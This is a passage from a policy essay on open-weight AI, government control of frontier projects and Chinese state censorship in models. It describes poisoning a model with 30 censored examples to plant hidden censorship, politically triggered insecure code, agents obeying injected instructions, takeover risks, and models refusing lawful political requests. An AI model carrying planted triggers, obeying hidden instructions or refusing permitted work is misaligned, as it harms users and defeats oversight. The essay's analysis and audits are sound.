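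Openness also changes who is likely to win, as a simple model in Bostrom's notes helps to show. In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has all the ideas with probability (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k*, and a team of *n* has them with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has a 65% chance. For a project that needs three ideas, the lone researcher succeeds 0.1% of the time and the team 28% of the time, so the team is about 276 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the three ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

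Openness favours small groups when ideas are scarce. When compute is scarce, Bostrom expects openness to favour the already rich and powerful, because everyone has the ideas but only some can afford the machines. Frontier training runs now cost billions of dollars, so current conditions are much closer to scarce compute. If developers published all their methods today, large companies and governments with large data centres would probably benefit most in the race to build the next frontier model.

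Anthropic has recently tried to use some of its lead in the way Bostrom described. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, though smaller experiments continued. If the best open-weight models are about six months behind, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, a six-week delay uses nearly a quarter of the lead over them. But Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies with closed models, and keeping weights private does little to reduce the pressure from them. Amodei wants legislation because voluntary measures by single companies are not enough.

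### The charge of commercial interest

Closed companies would profit from many of the rules they recommend. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", saying it used fear of AI to obtain rules that would shut out its competitors. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was also among those who accused Anthropic of protecting its business when it declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes Amodei's policy proposals more mildly, as partly sincere and partly a way to build Anthropic's credibility and strengthen its market position.

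Amodei answered his critics again in August, in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the largest companies and spare smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the compute it needs, and for the same reason he thought open models were only a partial remedy. Sacks replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided mostly with Amodei and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

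The comparison with restaurants doesn't address the whole complaint. A small restaurant can pass the same inspection as a large one, but a sufficiently capable open model might be unable to pass a safety test no matter how much its developer spent. Exemptions for small companies wouldn't help a developer like Moonshot, whose models are near the frontier.

All three of Amodei's measures would also help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and a company with revenue running at $65 billion a year can easily pay for tests. But he rejects a ban on Chinese models, though he admits it would protect American companies from competition. He also wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own releases, and the November delay came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. One would not expect this from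 a company that only wanted to keep competitors out.

Nvidia and many other signatories of the July letter also stand to profit from their position. Motives are therefore a poor guide to who is right, and the arguments about irreversible release would be just as strong if a university had made them.

### A few companies are easier to command

A more serious objection is that withholding leaves the strongest AI with a handful of companies, which a government can direct or take over much more easily than thousands of independent users. The best evidence for this comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter against Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that this kind of letter let the department impose a licence requirement on one named company. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this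 an unprecedented use of laws on the transfer of sensitive technology, because the government applied them to the mere use of a model.

The government continued to choose customers after that. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release of a new model on 26 June at the administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The British government began to study how losing access to American frontier models would harm the country, according to Kahn's summary of a Financial Times report.

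Bostrom had considered this problem nine years earlier. He thought openness about code and science makes it harder for a government to nationalise AI, because more people in more countries can do the work and there is less private material to seize. He thought openness about capabilities makes it easier, because a government can see when and where to step in. Amodei's programme would keep the strongest models closed and require companies to reveal their capabilities to government agencies or licensed testers. By Bostrom's reasoning, both measures would make nationalisation easier.

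*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, warns, much as Forethought does, that powerful AI could allow a sudden seizure of power, for example through automated drones that obey unlawful orders. He would therefore let the government block models only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Private organisations could do the testing under government supervision, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

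These limits would be worth having, but they would apply only to the new law. The administration did not need a testing law in June because export law already gave it the power it wanted. Congress would have to restrict those older powers as well, or a president who disliked a company could keep using them.

The need for security also pushes companies towards the government. Withholding a model achieves little if a foreign state steals its weights, and that state would then have a model that journalists and small companies do not. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers, and Amodei asks AI companies in his essay to work with the government against the most capable attackers. A company that depends on intelligence agencies for protection will find it harder to refuse their requests.

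Still, a company with a closed model can refuse to let a government use it for certain purposes, as Anthropic did over domestic surveillance. Publishing the weights gives up that power, because the government can then run the model without the developer's permission. The value of being able to refuse depends on what happens to the company afterward. Anthropic could challenge the government in court, where it won one of its two cases and lost the other. A Chinese company that defied Beijing could not count on an independent judge.

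## The case for and against a government-led project

People who distrust the government may find it reassuring that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon. Others find it alarming that a private company can decide what an elected government's armed forces may do with AI. Some of them want the government to direct the most advanced AI work itself.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His case is mainly a prediction that the US government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because officials would by then see it as a decisive military technology. The government might set up a joint venture with the AI and cloud companies instead of nationalising them, and deal with them much as the Pentagon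 deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would be in charge.

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of espionage is reason enough for the project. He doubts that a private company could keep a superintelligent model's weights from Chinese intelligence. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and their data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, stating that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a more cautious finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. The risk of espionage is a good reason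 for the government to help with security, but the government could guard a data centre without deciding what the company trains there.

The argument from legitimacy does support government control. Democracies put armed force under elected governments, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first. He would not leave it to a chief executive, just as he would not let Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the special arrangements AI companies made to govern themselves collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

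He also thinks competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. Regulators would be too slow if the situation changed every week. But he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

Aschenbrenner opposed publishing the strongest models because China could download them and then build more data centres than the United States. He was happy for developers to publish models a couple of years behind the frontier, but the best open-weight models are now much closer to the frontier than that.

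### The Commission's recommendation, and what followed

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Commission also wanted the project to have a "DX rating", which gives the Pentagon priority access to equipment and services.

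The 800-page report offered little evidence that such a race was under way. Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the report didn't mention AGI or the Manhattan Project anywhere outside the recommendation, although one chapter covered AI competition with China. He suspected that the recommendation was a trial balloon.

Congress has not created the programme, and the leading companies remain separate competitors. Aschenbrenner was right that the government would become much more involved, but in 2026 it did so mostly by restricting companies. It has also favoured selling advanced AI chips to China, as Ball complained in a post that Kahn quoted. A government determined to win a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do that. Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong.

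### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. They argue that under these assumptions, a race to build superintelligence could lead to war, to the loss of control over AI, or to the end of democracy in the country that wins.

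An American project could provoke a war. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia could reasonably see the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons to limit the response. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how close the project was, or expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be too close for the Americans to spare any time for safety.

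Better security would not solve the problem. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and if China can steal the results, the United States gains no lead. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

Loss of control also becomes more dangerous under these premises, because a system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat its owner's. To get that far ahead of everyone else, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

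Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would each rather hold back if they trust the other to do the same. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. But the answer depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 points, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the United States should race whatever China did. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high number, because he expects an American victory to protect democracy.

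The danger of war is more an argument against racing than against government ownership. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack a government project, it would have nearly as much reason to attack OpenAI. Still, a government project might convince China that a race had begun. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who spent two weeks talking to people in China, asked what might make the Chinese government take AGI more seriously. Most people did not know, but one suggestion was that a prominent American state project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was dominance. A few conversations cannot establish what Beijing would do, but the possibility matters to anyone who wants to keep an American lead.

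Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors similarly warned in March 2025 that an American bid for exclusive control could provoke China to retaliate, possibly with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. The essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. By building the atomic bomb, the United States made sure that the Soviet Union would want one too, and the Manhattan Project's leaders had no plan for what came next.

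### One project or several

A democratic government could also direct AI development without merging all projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones and finds the effect of centralizing on racing and security hard to predict.

A single project would end the race between American companies, although regulation could also slow that race, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. Pooling compute might also give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause later. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by pooling its own compute. Politicians who set up a project to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

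A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to stop weaker states and criminals from stealing model weights than to stop China, which would have the means and the motive to try harder.

The effect on power is clearer. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, so the public gets access to them. A single project would not face that pressure. It would also be closer to the government, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could promise to sell access or to accept outside checks, but could later change its mind.

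Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it thinks nobody should be confident either way. Its researchers put the risk of a catastrophe from AI that acts against its developers' intentions below 10%. Someone who puts that risk much higher could reasonably prefer a single project, because every additional project is another chance for a fatal mistake.

They also disagree with Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. The government can also meet many of its military needs through contracts, as it does for most other technology.

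### Control without ownership

The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 illustrate how much the government can already do. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose". In February, after Anthropic insisted on its exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models, Kahn reported. On 3 March, the Pentagon designated the company under two supply-chain laws.

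Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why two courts reached opposite results. The California court held that one law required a hostile motive and found that Anthropic had none. The appeals court in Washington held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, required only a reasonable fear that the product would be unreliable. The Pentagon had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The appeals court also resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

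The court's majority wrote that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By that reasoning, the Pentagon could probably exclude any supplier that openly builds limits into its models. The ruling does not stop other agencies from buying Claude, and it covers contractors only in their work for the Pentagon.

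On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

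The June export order took effect much faster. It reportedly came after Amazon described a way around the safeguards, which made the White House worry about Chinese access (RANE, 2026). Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards, MeriTalk reported.

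Some people saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Others told Anthropic that it had invited the order by describing its own model as dangerous. The evidence fits both explanations. Officials lifted the order in return for better safeguards, which is consistent with a real security concern. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, that concern does not easily explain why they restricted only Anthropic.

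In these disputes the government was much better at stopping Anthropic than at directing it. The company lost business but did not give up its limits on military use. The Defense Production Act might let the government go further. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president can use it to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the supply of materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the act might let the government reserve so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but this would be close to nationalisation. Whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

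### Preventing abuse at home

Aschenbrenner trusts the institutions that already restrain the American military: courts, Congress, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because neither Congress nor the vice-president knew about the Manhattan Project. He also wants allies to take part, as in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons without each other's consent.

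But another part of his essay undermines his trust in the generals. He warns that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the same AI could likewise do without generals. Aschenbrenner also expects major changes every week during the most dangerous year, and the courts may be too slow to keep up. More than eight months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the Washington case was still open, and the June order ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling.

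Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders. They doubt that people working quickly and in secret could achieve this, and suspect no democratic institution could restrain whoever controlled such a system. They would therefore prefer a verifiable international agreement not to build it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government project is a good idea but proposes ways to make one safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of new models or the expansion of a model's permissions. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, or dispute safety decisions anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and the project would prepare for an attempted power grab from within. These measures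 should work well against carelessness but would be much weaker against a president prepared to ignore the board.

Forethought has not seen a convincing answer to that problem, so it suggests limiting what a central project does. The project could train and test models, but it would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Opposition parties and newspapers could then buy AI nearly as good as the government's. Forethought suggests that if development stayed private, the government could make the leading company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would keep the rivals from falling very far behind without requiring anyone to publish the weights.

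## Whether state censorship survives in a published model

Supporters of open weights are only partly right that people outside China can run a Chinese model without Chinese censorship. China is a good test case because its law requires developers to control their models' political output, and several of its leading developers publish their weights.

### How Chinese law reaches a model

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. Companies registered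 238 services in 2024.

Officials leave the censoring to the companies, as they do with social media, and can fine or shut down those that do it badly. After a campaign in the spring and summer of 2025, the internet regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive text.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't directly cover a model that someone downloads and runs in Brazil. But training one model is cheaper than training two, so restrictions meant for a Chinese chatbot can end up in weights that people use all over the world.

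Technical standards give companies more specific instructions. A February 2024 document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), calls for a library of banned keywords, a bank of test questions and tests of whether a model refuses when it should. A later draft, held under the same title in the AI-law archive AGORA, would bar developers from collecting data from any source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy". CSET points out in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, its translation of a related draft, that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. In its 2025 translation of the final standard, CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are racing to release models.

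A developer can comply with state censorship at three stages. It can choose the model's training data, fine-tune the model to refuse or give the official answer, and run a filter on its servers that checks questions and answers. Downloaded weights keep the effects of the training data and fine-tuning but don't include the filter.

### Filters on the server

Server filters are fairly easy to spot because they often replace an answer with an error message. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwan's status, found such errors in the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 646 sensitive prompts on DeepSeek's hosted service. Some prompts produced an error message, while on others the model's final answer diverged from its written reasoning, which a simple filter would not explain. Pan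 and Xu also found that consumer chatbots could end and delete an entire conversation.

Some censorship that appears to come from a model comes from the provider hosting it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 Chinese and Western models on 50 accurate claims critical of China, and attributed some of the blocking to the provider. Ten of the models handled these claims much as they handled other political claims.

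The China specialist Samm Sacks argues, according to Semafor, that a model's safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. She is right about users' data and filters, but her argument doesn't cover what a developer has trained into the model.

### What the weights contain

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 outside the company's own chatbot. They took 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and wrote 30 questions on each. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them.

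The researchers also collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but that three Western models did not treat as harmful. In 97% of these cases R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It refused outright in fewer than 3%, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

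When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

DeepSeek's V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored 0.3% or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because the researchers chose the questions based on what R1 censored. This can't explain much of the gap, though, because R1 also censored most of the fresh questions. DeepSeek probably added most of R1's censorship late in training.

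The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got less dramatic results when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's V3.1 followed the party line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

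Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed on average with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with September's because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. They also measure something different from Naseh and colleagues' rates, since a model can avoid a question completely without repeating any talking points.

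CAISI is not neutral. Its September announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But academic studies have reached conclusions similar to CAISI's.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% and got about 22% completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the difference.

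A model might also refuse political requests because it is generally cautious. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked this by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't do so for a Chinese one.

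The models refused 60% of requests for help organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused even 54% of requests for help organising in support of the government. This matches what political scientists have found about Chinese censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than criticism. In Chinese, the models often sent users to official channels instead of refusing. Such evasions made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

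Pan and Xu, and Liu and colleagues, mostly used hosted services, so they can't determine how much of the censorship came from the models' weights. The tests of R1 show that much of it can come from the weights.

### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence models that they don't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

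To see whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on different sets of Chinese documents. After the model was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

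Commercial models show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine people who compared answers about China without knowing their source rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, ChatGPT and Claude were more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries might write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, but the experiment on Llama makes press control a more plausible explanation.

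Smaller languages are more exposed to state media because they have less other text on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Downloading a model does not remove this material, and neither does choosing an American one. A developer could leave official websites out of the training data, but only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other places where the text had spread.

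### Retraining a censored model

To remove R1's censorship, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and fine-tuned the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The resulting model, R1 1776, refused none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,000 questions, and Perplexity found that its reasoning was about as good as R1's.

A model that answers a question may still get it wrong. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with ones they had managed to get from the original R1. Two OpenAI models acted as judges, and both rated the original more accurate more often, GPT-4.1 in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 marked as an error R1 1776's description of the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges also make mistakes.

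Compressing a model can also bring the censorship back. Companies often compress models to save memory, by storing each weight less precisely. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compares compressed and uncompressed copies of a smaller version of R1 1776. The compressed copy refused questions on ten groups of topics that the uncompressed copy answered, including the Tiananmen protests. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without erasing them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service ran a compressed version, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one during development.

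Censoring a model does not necessarily remove the underlying facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored subjects, which the models often answered falsely but sometimes got right. They then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. One model gave 26% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question before this training, and 73% after it. Since the training examples contained none of these facts, the model's weights must already have held them. Other methods worked on larger models, including a later version of R1, but none removed every falsehood.

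Fine-tuning is thus a promising way to recover facts that a developer has trained a model to hide, but it can't recover facts that were missing from the training data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view of R1, treating its censorship as something that can be changed but is not just a surface layer to be removed.

Confirming that the retraining worked requires testing the exact copy people will use, in each language they will use, and checking its answers for accuracy as well as refusals. Open weights make this possible, but most users will depend on a company such as Perplexity to do it, and Perplexity's own testing missed the problem with compression.

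### Hidden flaws

Flaws in computer code are harder for a user to notice than a stock answer about Tiananmen. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned groups or places that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so no server filter was involved.

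CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks. It combined each with 121 settings that were irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or a financial institution in Tibet, and ran every combination five times. Without any added setting, 19% of R1's answers had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the setting was an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong religious movement in 45% of cases, sometimes after it had worked out a detailed plan for the code.

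Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst result. There is some support for this. With 250 answers per setting, even if R1's true rate were 19% everywhere, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of the 120 added settings would reach 27.2%. Repeated answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, which makes a fluke more likely. CrowdStrike's broader finding that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code is better evidence, though the company didn't publish figures for each. Another AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

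If the effect is real, it may be an accidental result of training. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that the association spread to its code. Researchers have seen similar side effects when they trained other models to behave badly in one narrow way. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek planted the effect to harm the government's opponents. An accident also seems more likely because a saboteur would probably want a larger and more reliable effect. But CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training data and could not test either explanation.

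A smaller model distilled from R1 often had even stronger biases in its code, although Naseh and colleagues had found almost no political censorship in the same model. Evidently, a model can lose its visible censorship and still have biases that are harder to see.

CAISI found another security problem when it tested DeepSeek's models as agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed such instructions 12 times as often as those running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The weakness need not be deliberate either. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to talk out of their safeguards, and the company may just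 have put less work into security.

Deliberately planting a behaviour in a model would not be hard. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have noticed nothing. The fine-tuning did leave traces. The censorship spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

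Auditors can't find such behaviour by inspecting the weights, so they mostly have to guess what might trigger it. Tibet and Falun Gong were obvious guesses, but a saboteur could choose a company's name or a date, and auditors can't test every phrase.

Casademunt and colleagues tested current methods on an easier problem, where the auditors already know which subjects are censored. The simplest method was among the best. They showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was true. This caught falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model to confess to errors in its last answer worked on one Qwen model but very badly on the other. A method that tries to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts helped little. These methods look for false statements, so they might not catch insecure code at all.

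### Models from democracies

Western developers also influence what their models say about politics. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. Models in all groups refused to answer or left out important information, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results varied by region and language, but American models also differed among themselves on progressive values.

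American models also show a version of the pattern that Liu and colleagues found, refusing 23% of requests about political activity in China and none of the same requests about a foreign democracy. The researchers did not establish why. The developers may want to avoid putting people in China at risk, and whatever the reason, the refusals do not protect the American government.

Some of the influence comes from owners. According to Waight and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI admitted that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. Uren notes that Grok has also generated claims that Musk is fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

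Democratic governments can affect training data too. The developers of TildeOpen, a European model, filtered out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a Latvian regulator's decisions to block Russian state media, which are binding across the European Union. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so unfiltered Russian text would give the model a distorted picture. That is a good reason, and they disclosed the filtering, but they still relied partly on a government's judgement about which sources were acceptable.

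The main difference is that Chinese developers have much less choice. Every chatbot that could influence public opinion in China has to meet the same political rules before it launches, while an American who dislikes Grok's politics can use Claude instead. Open weights are useful against either kind of control. Outsiders can retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss the way Perplexity retrained R1, but if they find a bias in Claude, they have to ask Anthropic to fix it.

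## What authoritarian governments gain from open models

Perplexity could retrain R1 to discuss Tiananmen because anyone can download the weights and change them. Armies and police forces can do the same for their own purposes. A government may also gain influence abroad when its country's companies publish models that foreigners come to rely on. Most of the evidence on both points concerns China.

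### Soldiers and police officers as users

The first well-known case involved an American model. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) carried a Reuters report on ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions about military matters and hoped it would eventually help with strategic planning and command decisions. Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft. A separate paper described using Llama to help police process large amounts of data.

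It is unclear how well ChatBIT worked. Its makers didn't say how they had measured its performance or whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they could have achieved much with 100,000 military dialogues, when developers train most such models on trillions of words and word fragments. That comparison is unfair, because fine-tuning takes far less data than training from scratch. Perplexity retrained the much larger R1 with fewer than 100,000 examples.

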